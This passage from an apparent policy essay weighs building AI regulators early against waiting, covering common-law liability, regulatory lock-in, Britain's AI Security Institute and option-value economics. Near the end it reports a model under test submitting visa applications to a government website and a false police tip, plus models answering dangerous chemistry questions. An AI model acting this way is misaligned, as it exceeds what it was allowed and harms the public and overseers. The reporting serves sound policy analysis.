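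The law may need to require incident reports too, because a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss. In October 2026 the British government said it would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In 2021 MathiasKB had listed a database of AI accidents and near misses among the suggested improvements to the European draft.

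A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could hardly force an American company to share an unreleased model against the US government's wishes. The strongest reason to give an early regulator legal powers may be that using them is also a skill, and a team that only tests models gets no practice in ordering a company to stop or defending that order in court.

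### Who shapes a young institution

MathiasKB saw a new institution as an opportunity for sympathetic recruits. *How does the EU AI Act work*, a later talk on the AI Office, similarly described the set-up period as full of opportunities to shape how the law would work. But others can use these opportunities too. Stix warns that whoever founds an institution and sets its first directions could gain a "first mover advantage".

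AI companies have the money and the motive to influence how they are regulated. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial financial backing. The proposal may be good, but Anthropic would be among the companies tested. Hiring raises a similar difficulty, since the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for their developers. AISI advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These staff may be harder for a company to mislead, or they may share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

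Every new institution is malleable at first, whether it opens in 2026 or 2036, so this favors an early start only if the people available to shape the regulator now are better than those who would shape it later. That could be true if AI companies keep growing richer and more influential, though public concern about AI could also bring in more outsiders later to balance them.

### What would defeat the case

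The case depends most on the assumption that practice with today's AI will help in regulating transformative AI. Governments can prepare for the wrong threat. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for the asymptomatic transmission that defined COVID-19. A regulator that spent ten years perfecting tests for chatbots could be similarly unprepared for systems that run companies or do their own research.

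Even useful practice would not justify an early start if mistakes made in setting up a regulator usually lasted beyond the period when they did little harm. The staff might become very skilled and still have to apply a bad mandate. And if expert teams without regulatory powers could learn nearly everything that matters, governments would have good reason to build those teams early but could leave the regulator until later.

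The case for building regulators early also depends on the pace of AI progress. A government would lose little by waiting if it could set up a competent regulator in a few months and count on that much warning. MathiasKB expected European rules to have considerable influence abroad if AI improved gradually, because companies would not want to lose European customers. If progress came in sudden jumps, MathiasKB expected companies and governments to race to be first and the EU to struggle for influence, however experienced its regulators were.

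## The case for waiting

Critics of early AI regulators worry that legislators will act before they understand AI, and they expect the resulting mistakes to outlast whatever the regulators learn. They consider this a greater danger than the one supporters fear, that governments will have no practice when they need it. They also argue that waiting would not leave AI lawless, because rules against fraud, negligence and defective products already apply to it. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), calls this position "a defense of doing less".

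### Wonder, fear and legislation

Dickinson sees the same cycle from the printing press to ChatGPT. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then legislators restrict it. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and the Senate held hearings. Publishers tried to avoid regulation by adopting a strict code, which shaped American comics for decades.

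Elevators are Dickinson's most useful example because both courts and legislatures dealt with them. Courts mostly handled early accidents under ordinary negligence law, which asks whether someone took reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, slower than most people walk. In 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators to have licenses, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

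Most of these alarms turned out to be false. But companies went on selling asbestos and leaded gasoline for decades after doctors had warned about them, and a list that included those cases would suggest that governments react too slowly. Some of the elevator laws were also sensible. Early freight elevators often failed catastrophically, as Dickinson says, and some statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. A record of false alarms is a good reason not to treat public fear as evidence of danger, but it doesn't show whether the fear of a particular technology is justified.

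### What legislators do not know

Dickinson's deeper argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to run a society well. Each person has a small part of it, and much of it is never written down. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors, software, local roads, local weather and how much risk each person would accept for a faster journey. Some of this knowledge does not exist until people have to make a choice.

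Dickinson notes that after at least a century of research, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. A recent federal draft report linked a single daily drink to liver cirrhosis and several cancers, while a National Academies review associated moderate drinking with lower overall mortality. AI is a much newer subject, and Dickinson argues that if legislators turn guesses about it into binding rules, their errors become law.

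However, this is not really an argument for waiting. If legislators cannot obtain the knowledge even in principle, legislators in 2036 will lack it too. Dickinson accepts this, and thinks laws aimed at particular technologies should be rare at any time. Anyone who wants to wait for better information has to assume that the missing facts will eventually become available. Some probably will, since researchers can test whether a model can break into a power company's network. Hayek's argument is stronger against a rule on how chatbots should talk to lonely people, whose needs differ and who may not know what would help them.

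Legislators who don't know enough about an industry tend to ask its companies for information. In 2018 a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy in California, and legislators rushed through their own bill to preempt it. According to Dickinson, they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the resulting law was easier for large companies to comply with than for small ones. Dickinson concedes that the law expanded users' rights. Waiting would make legislators less dependent on AI companies only if people outside those companies learned about AI in the meantime.

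A law can also come to cover things legislators never considered. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and made it an offense to exceed "authorized access" to certain computers. Ten years later it extended the law to practically every machine on the internet. Once most offices had computers, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was arguably committing a federal crime. Judges disagreed about that reading for decades before the Supreme Court rejected it in 2021. This is a clear case of drift, but the clause was vague rather than detailed, and prosecutors and private litigants enforced it without a specialist regulator.

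### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would leave most AI harms to the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, and *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes the same proposal. An injured person sues, and the court works out which rule covers the injury. Both sides produce evidence, including some that nobody outside the company may have seen before. A judge or jury decides who is responsible, later courts follow the reasoning, and companies change their products to avoid paying again. Nobody has to predict where the technology is going. Dickinson and Frazier add that private plaintiffs sue to recover their losses, whatever the president or an agency would prefer.

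One of Dickinson's examples is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. If the other driver is hurt and sues the manufacturer for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If she claims that the design was defective, she usually has to show that a reasonable alternative was available. Both are difficult, because the fault could lie in the code, the training data or the way several systems interacted, and even an expert may not be able to trace it through a neural network.

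Courts have dealt with this problem before. In 1863 a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a passer-by in England, who could not show what had gone wrong upstairs. The court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the dealer had to prove that he had not been. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It could also help the injured driver. In 2013 a US court let claims about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software fault. Another option is strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness.

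Dickinson also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and machines doing the same task. This standard would become stricter as the technology improves, without anyone having to amend it. Suppose human drivers cause five crashes per million miles and self-driving cars cause two. While humans drive 80 percent of the miles, the average is 4.4, so a self-driving model that causes three crashes passes. When self-driving cars cover 80 percent of the miles, the average falls to 2.6 and the same model fails.

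Dickinson does not choose between these options, and adds another, which is to change nothing and let the injured driver rely on insurance. This flexibility makes it harder for the company to know what the law requires. Litigation can also end without an answer. In *Huang v. Tesla*, which Dickinson cites, a driver died when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot. The plaintiffs blamed the design and Tesla blamed an inattentive driver, but the company settled in 2024 before a jury could decide. Dickinson's account of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona relies on an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, a permanent federal body.

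### Harm that nobody can repay

Dickinson writes that legal remedies should come "after the harm, not before the idea". This makes sense for a single car crash, where the manufacturer can pay the victim and fix the fault. It works much less well if an AI system helps cause a disaster that costs more than the system's developer is worth.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society. The shareholders can lose no more than $100 billion, so the measure is worth at most $1 billion to them. If it costs $3 billion, the threat of lawsuits will not persuade them to pay for it. Insurance could narrow the gap, but only if insurers were willing to cover losses on that scale, and no payment could adequately compensate victims who had died.

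Dickinson and Frazier reply that the common law has long coped with complex systems such as industrial machinery, pharmaceuticals and aviation. But medicines and aircraft also need a regulator's approval, so two of these three examples show courts working alongside a regulator. Dickinson and Frazier also admit that courts can be slow, but argue that this may be better than locking in a mistake. That is plausible when harm builds up gradually and a court can stop it partway. They accept that temporary statutes may have to fill the gaps for truly novel risks that affect whole systems.

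### California's furniture test

Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies and compliance staff come to depend on them. The effects of a statute also spread beyond its jurisdiction, since a company may find it easier to follow one large market's rules everywhere. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of California's furniture flammability standard, which spread across the United States along with potentially toxic chemicals whose health harms people understood only later.

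From 1975 California required furniture foam to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Adding flame retardants was the cheapest way to pass, and many manufacturers made all their American furniture that way to avoid running separate product lines, according to *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* puts use of one retardant, PentaBDE, in the United States and Canada at about 46,000 metric tons between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. The chemicals escaped into house dust, and *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports blood levels 7 to 10 times higher in California than elsewhere in the two countries.

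However, the harmful detail was in a state bureau's 12-second test, not in a statute. *Oversight Hearing on State Furniture Flammability Standards* (Wieckowski, 2012), a memo for a California legislative committee, quotes the law as saying only that furniture "shall be fire retardant". Even the test did not require chemicals. Some of the health risk was also known early. In 1977, two years after the test took effect, federal regulators banned one flame retardant from children's sleepwear. Manufacturers stopped using another in sleepwear in 1978 because it was a probable carcinogen, but in 2012 it was still the main chemical used to pass California's furniture test.

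Governor Jerry Brown asked the bureau to revise the standard in June 2012. A new test, which checked whether furniture would smolder, took effect in January 2014, according to the California Bureau of Household Goods and Services' *Technical Bulletin 117-2013 FAQ's* (2019). The old test still had defenders, including the Vinyl Institute (2014), an industry group that complained California had abandoned it for "false reasons". The bureau had kept a bad rule for almost four decades, though replacing it took only about 18 months. The bureau's job was fire safety, and in 2012 the committee was still asking whether it could work with health agencies when setting standards.

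This supports the warning that a regulator's early choices can last and spread, but it gives little reason to prefer the common-law alternative, because a woman with fertility problems could hardly have proved in court that dust from a particular sofa had caused them. The original concern about fire was also real. *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test* links a quarter of deaths in American home fires to upholstered furniture, though it notes doubts about whether the retardants were effective at the levels manufacturers used.

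### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US agencies to study the environmental effects of projects such as roads and pipelines before approving them. The largest projects need a full environmental impact statement. Dickinson and Frazier cite these statements as an example of paperwork that persists although little is known about its value, and say an average one may cost $250,000 to $2 million.

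Their figure comes from a 2003 estimate, the only government-wide one available according to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. GAO adds that fewer than 1 percent of reviews are full statements. About 95 percent concern routine activities that need no detailed study. GAO found little information on costs and benefits, and the benefits it describes, such as catching design problems before they become expensive, are hard to count. The data are too poor to show whether the statements are worthwhile.

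Critics of the law blame judges for much of the burden. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) says Congress gave so little guidance on what a statement must contain that judges created "a vast body of federal common law" to fill the gap. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly accuses some lower courts of using a procedural duty to obstruct infrastructure. In May 2025 the Supreme Court agreed that a "legislative acorn" had become a "judicial oak" and told courts to defer more to agencies, according to Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025).

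This example is a problem for people who want courts to govern AI. Congress passed a short, general law that no agency had authority to enforce, and judges worked out the details case by case. GAO notes that some people say opponents of projects went to court because the law had no enforcer. The comparison has limits, because these lawsuits challenged an agency's paperwork before a project went ahead, while a negligence claim seeks compensation from a company for an injury. Still, judges can build up requirements that are as hard to remove as a regulator's.

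Removing them took decades. By January 2026, Republicans and many Democrats agreed that the law was causing long delays, according to Associated Press' *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026), but disagreed about how far to restrict lawsuits. The White House rescinded its regulations under the law that month. Congress had already amended the law in 2023, and on 1 December 2026 the House sent President Trump a bill with stricter deadlines and limits on court review. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) calls the bill's changes the most substantial since the original Act.

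### Rules, regulators and powers in reserve

Much of the case for waiting applies to detailed rules rather than to the bodies that oversee them. An office that tested AI models and published the results would not impose a detailed rule such as a 12-second flame test. Dickinson is also content with the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, under which a permanent regulator enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Dickinson thinks the Act already covers websites that trick people into buying subscriptions, so no new law is needed.

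Some of Dickinson's objections do apply to regulators. The public blames the US Food and Drug Administration if it approves a harmful drug, but the patients who die because it delays a good one are hard to identify, so its staff have reason to be too cautious. An AI licensing body would probably face the same pressure. Regulators also choose whom to investigate, and may favor companies they hope to work for. These problems would also affect a regulator founded in 2036, so they are a stronger argument against giving a regulator broad powers than against founding one early.

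If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want narrow statutes that expire unless renewed and require a later review of their effects. They also suggest "sunrise" clauses, which would delay a rule until the agency enforcing it had enough expertise. They doubt that politicians will have the patience for this. But the delayed rule would never take effect unless somebody built that expertise first, so their second-best option needs some of the early preparation that MathiasKB wanted. Other advocates of restraint have also accepted some legislation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article published after the November elections, welcomed the chance to pass "light-touch regulation".

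Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses an idea from finance to explain what a government gains by waiting. The option to build a factory later is valuable to a company because it can first see whether customers appear. Regulators can likewise act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Rinehart argues that American regulators already have plenty of authority, including product recalls, consumer protection powers and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

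The comparison works best for a government that already has a capable regulator, since other governments would first have to create one. Existing powers also fit some risks better than others. A recall could remove a faulty AI toy from shops, but it would do little about a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. For existential risks, Rinehart writes, "detection is more important than prevention". A government that followed this advice would need skilled testers before the danger appeared.

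## The case for building capacity and holding back rules

Rinehart's case for waiting assumes that a government can act later if it needs to. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments mostly lack this ability for advanced AI and should start building it at once, but hold off on restrictive rules until the need for them is clear. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, and published the essay on 20 April. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold has presented the same idea at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as an alternative to regulating AI now or doing nothing.

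### Four assumptions

The essay rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI could realistically arrive within ten years. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how society should handle them. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists to start.

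Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, and a shorter article by Bullock (2026) requires only some possibility within about 15 years. They support the third by comparing AI to nuclear technology. Someone who thinks governments overregulated nuclear power stations would still oppose letting private individuals buy nuclear weapons. The comparison works only if transformative AI has military uses on roughly that scale. That is plausible, but slightly at odds with the assumption that nobody knows what the technology will be able to do.

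The fourth assumption separates Winter and Bullock from people who would simply wait, and Britain's experience gives it mixed support. AISI hired researchers and began testing models within months, but three years later it still had no legal power to demand access to one. Congress is slow too, passing only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. Governments may therefore hire skilled staff faster than Winter and Bullock suggest, but take longer to gain legal powers. If restrictive rules are postponed until a danger is obvious, a government that needs a new law may understand the danger well and still be unable to act in time.

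### Tape recorders and the early internet

Winter and Bullock want to hold back rules because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which they say the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Digital tape recorders had made it possible to copy music without losing quality, and record companies feared that people would stop buying it. The Act required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. But it largely left out general-purpose computers, which soon became the obvious way to copy music. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that an early portable MP3 player was also outside the Act.

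They contrast this with the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight. With the recording law, legislators regulated the device in front of them and missed the computer, which mattered more. But the mistake did fairly little harm, because the Act did little about computers and people went on using them. California's furniture test is a better example of an early rule that did lasting damage.

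Congress did pass some early internet legislation, including a 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Critics in both parties have spent years trying to narrow that protection, but large companies grew large under it and had strong reasons to defend it. A decision to leave an industry alone can therefore become as hard to reverse as a decision to regulate it, which is a reason to be careful with both.

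### What governments would do now

Winter and Bullock say that governments can prepare without regulating, by which they mean without restricting what companies may build. Several of their measures would still be legal duties. Companies would have to publish some information about their models and the risks those models pose, and report more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. Publishing information lets outside researchers check a company's claims, while confidential reporting protects trade secrets and details that might help an attacker.

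The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, covering the results of companies' safety tests and their protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would revive such reporting and later add audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

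Employees could also report dangers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects certain staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. A company could probably have released a model with Mythos's hacking ability, without warning anyone, and broken no law, so an employee who reported the danger might not have been protected. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even if nobody has done anything illegal.

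Governments would also share information among their own agencies and with allies, and tell AI companies which safety information they can exchange without breaking antitrust law. They would write voluntary standards for protecting models against theft, and could require companies that want federal contracts to meet them. Delaying the release of a dangerous model achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen a copy.

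To support testing, Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate, and to subsidize independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They want any rules to be flexible. For example, an agency would define which models count as frontier and update the definition. A rule could also take effect only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model can help with biological weapons. They also oppose broad federal preemption of state AI laws before a federal system exists to replace them.

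They consider hiring the most important measure. Governments should employ more AI experts than their current work requires, because spare staff can respond quickly in an emergency. In the United States, this might include a reserve corps of people from private companies whom the government could call in. In the EU, it would mean faster hiring and less pressure to balance the nationalities of staff.

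### Slow to build and hard to change

Winter and Bullock think this plan spares governments the choice between gaining practice and avoiding lock-in, because rules create the lock-in, while practice comes from building capacity. They write that regulatory regimes are harder to change and more path-dependent than people tend to expect, so governments should delay them. Expertise and secure ways of handling information take years to build, so governments should begin now. A government that did both would have experienced staff when it eventually wrote its rules and fewer old rules to clear away.

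The word "radical" refers to how much they argue governments should be willing to put into preparation, which is almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. A £1 billion program with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing is still worth the money if the other 5 percent chance brings a benefit of more than £20 billion, which is small compared with the economic effect of an industrial revolution.

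If the program also had a 5 percent chance of causing an equally large loss, perhaps because a badly designed office gets in the way of a better one, the expected gain would disappear. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures. Their argument justifies spending a lot of money, but it cannot show that early capacity is safe from lock-in. Support in the legislature is also scarcer than money, since a government that uses it up on a reporting law may have none left for the next law.

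### Hammers and who holds them

A regulator with new tools may look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits that nobody can rule out abuse of the new authorities, or expect everyone to agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Winter and Bullock mainly reply that the tools are weak, since an office that receives reports and tests models cannot ban anything. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* raises a related worry about AI policy in general, that any risk can justify sweeping oversight if policymakers treat AI as one object instead of a system with several layers. An office for AI would be more open to this than an office for, say, cyberattacks on hospitals, but a narrow mandate would give up much of the flexibility that Winter and Bullock want.

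Flexibility may also weaken democratic control, because an agency can update its rules faster if it skips public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept this tension and would limit what legislatures delegate. But they argue that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project.

However, holding back formal rules doesn't guarantee transparency. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still hadn't published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An ordinary US regulation would have gone through public comment.

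Winter and Bullock worry most that a government will use its capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They think the US government was already abusing emergency powers against Anthropic after a contract dispute with the Department of War. So they leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, although they might want a government to have similar powers in a real emergency. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

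Their replies partly conflict. They rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, but closer White House oversight makes the problem worse if the White House is abusing its power. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build the expert staff the plan needs.

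CAISI's recent history gives the worry some support. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Some observers thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence. Even so, much of the capacity a government builds for a later emergency could be gone by the time the emergency comes.

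The remaining objection is that private bodies could do the work. Winter and Bullock agree that they should do a lot of it, but note that the main proposals, including Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, need a capable government office to license the private regulators. A group of companies also has no legal authority over a company that refuses to follow its standards. Current practice supports them on this point, since safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on evaluators they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

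### Experts without powers

Britain has come closest to trying the plan, although it has done more of the hiring and testing than of the mandatory reporting. In August 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. A month later the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI, and without access to those models the British government can hardly practice testing them.

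AISI's experience shows that an expert body without legal powers can get a prime minister's attention, though it still depends on others to act. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from the institute to a committee of MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, announced a new cabinet committee on AI.

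MPs had asked for more earlier that month. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act if AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training and block a model's deployment, with AISI supplying technical evidence.

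Winter and Bullock could call this a success, since Britain built its expertise first and would now have specialists to advise a regulator. A critic could reply that Britain spent three years acquiring experts who still cannot stop anything. Winter and Bullock's plan does not settle the disagreement, because under it governments would regulate once the need is clear, but it does not define how clear the need must be. Dormant rules would help, but legislators would have to choose the triggers early, with the same limited knowledge that made them hold back.

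An expert body may also practice only part of a regulator's job. In October 2026 Scale AI, a private company, published a chemistry test it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The 600 questions concern work that could have harmless or dangerous uses. Scale tried about 30 models and found that they often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. This is useful, but writing such tests gives officials no practice in using legal powers.

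New York State's new testing program can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A state law will require more disclosure from January 2027, including reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it won't give the program's researchers access to unreleased models.

The federal government has started to improvise. In October 2026 Anthropic told officials that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Another incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide. White House officials then said that reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White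 House AI reporting mandate*). Winter and Bullock expect roughly this kind of response from a government that waits for trouble before deciding how to collect information.

### Capacity can harden too

People who worry about lock-in can object that an office with a budget, a home department and a reporting system is already an institution. A permanent legal basis would protect CAISI's staff but would also make a poor choice of department or mandate harder to correct. Companies would build software and teams around the reporting forms. After five years, officials would be reluctant to change the questions, because the new answers could not be compared with the old ones.

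AISI's testing software, Inspect, could become hard to replace in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the standard tool for governments, AI companies and commercial testing firms. They expect this to lower costs for new firms, give British ones access to staff who already know the software, and keep AISI influential. These are the increasing returns that Pierson described, and they would also make it harder to switch to a better way of testing AI.

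These problems are probably less serious than those of a premature licensing system. A bad reporting question wastes some time and leaves officials less well informed, whereas a bad licensing rule can keep a good product off the market or let a dangerous one through. Radical optionality therefore seems to reduce lock-in, mainly by keeping restrictive rules out of the early design. The office's mandate and working habits would still form early, and those habits would influence the rules it eventually wrote.

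Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich extend the caution to the institution itself. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), they argue that governments should treat both the goals of AI regulation and its tools as tentative. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Regulators may be making a similar mistake about AI, and they do not yet know which methods or institutions will work.

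Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser accept, as Winter and Bullock do, that rules tend to persist. Winter and Bullock would therefore delay restrictive rules, but Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser regard delay as a decision with its own consequences, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They reject the idea that a government has only one chance to regulate AI. They want regulators to collect evidence continuously, revise rules routinely and examine their own methods of learning. For example, a testing office might check every year which of its tests had predicted real incidents, and drop the rest.

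This would address entrenched habits more directly than Winter and Bullock's plan, which focuses more on flexible rules for companies than on flexible regulatory offices. It is also harder to carry out. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that agreement on regulation is often hard to reach and that institutions favor stability. They wrote after the European Commission had announced plans to revise the AI Act, and commentators suspected that American pressure was behind the decision. Making a law easy to revise helps regulators apply what they learn, but it also makes it easier to change the law when a powerful government or company complains.

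## When waiting is worth its cost

Economists have studied a similar problem in wilderness development since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers plans to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. The French economist Claude Henry studied the same problem separately that year. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits makes development plans look better than they are, because it ignores the fact that a government can build later but cannot restore the wilderness once it has built.

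### Option value

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide again in ten years. Building now yields 2 units of benefit in the first decade. In the second decade the dam yields 10, whether it is built now or later. People in the second decade will value an untouched valley at either 0 or 16, with equal probability. The average is 8, less than the dam's 10, so a government that looks only at averages builds now and gets 12. A government that waits gives up the first 2 units, but it builds only if the valley turns out to be worth 0. It gets 10 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 13.

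Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If D is the later value of developing the land, W is the later value of the wilderness and E means the average over everything that might happen, then:

option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

This is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the best average result of choosing before they are known. It is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the new information. In the valley it is 13 − 10 = 3.

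Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Rinehart uses this version in comparing a regulator that keeps its powers in reserve to a company that waits to build a factory.

Fisher treated the two versions as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the land, which is 3 in the valley example. Dixit and Pindyck's version also subtracts what is lost by waiting, which leaves a net gain of 1. A government could therefore learn a lot by postponing a regulator and still be wrong to postpone it.

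Fisher also points out that the option has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If ten years pass without news about the valley, the government that waited gets 10 and the one that built gets 12. Someone who wants to delay an AI regulator should be able to say what the government will learn in the meantime, and who will learn it.

### Mistakes in both directions

In the valley, only building was irreversible, but *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains that with environmental rules, both acting and waiting usually have irreversible effects. A law that makes power stations install scrubbers to clean their smoke commits money that nobody can recover if the pollution proves harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so a government that waits cannot quickly undo the damage if the gases prove more harmful than expected.

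If pollution is permanent and controls are easy to relax, the government should worry mainly that the pollution will prove more harmful than expected, because it can loosen the rules if the harm proves smaller. If the pollution soon disappears but the control equipment is permanent, the government should worry mainly that the pollution will prove less harmful than expected, leaving companies with expensive equipment they never needed. A regulator that Congress cannot easily close resembles the permanent equipment, while a dangerous AI model that thousands of people have downloaded resembles the permanent pollution.

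Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyzes the tension between permanent pollution and the sunk cost of controlling it. In an earlier three-period model, Kolstad had found that if pollution is permanent and controls have no sunk cost, the prospect of learning quickly is a reason to pollute less now. If part of the cost of control is sunk, that prospect can justify polluting either less or more. Kolstad later added uncertainty to a well-known climate model and found that only the sunk cost of the equipment mattered. According to Pindyck's summary, warming builds up so slowly that people could always cut emissions a little more later. This reasoning might apply to an AI harm that grows gradually, such as students' dependence on chatbots, but it does not apply to a single release that nobody can reverse.

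In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) works out when a government should pay $4 billion to stop emissions of a pollutant that never breaks down. In his numerical example, the government should act at once if the amount in the environment grows predictably. If the amount also fluctuates at random, the government should wait until it reaches 6.7 million tons, or 16.2 million if the fluctuations are four times as large. Adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while waiting another month adds only a month's pollution.

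Pindyck concedes that treating the policy as completely irreversible may be extreme. That assumption would certainly be too strong for regulators, since more than half of the US agencies in Lewis's study had closed by the end of 1997. Still, politics can make a policy hard to undo even when the money spent on it can be recovered. The economist Charles Sims lists both political inflexibility and sunk costs as reasons for less protective policies, and notes that economists often find their effects to be larger than that of irreversible environmental damage.

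The possibility of a catastrophe can change whether waiting is worthwhile. Pindyck describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which a disaster permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. If pollution does not affect the chance of disaster, people should pollute more now, because restraint would not protect them. If the chance rises steeply with pollution, they should cut back early. Similarly, fear of an AI catastrophe is a reason to set up a regulator early only if the regulator would make the catastrophe less likely.

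### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

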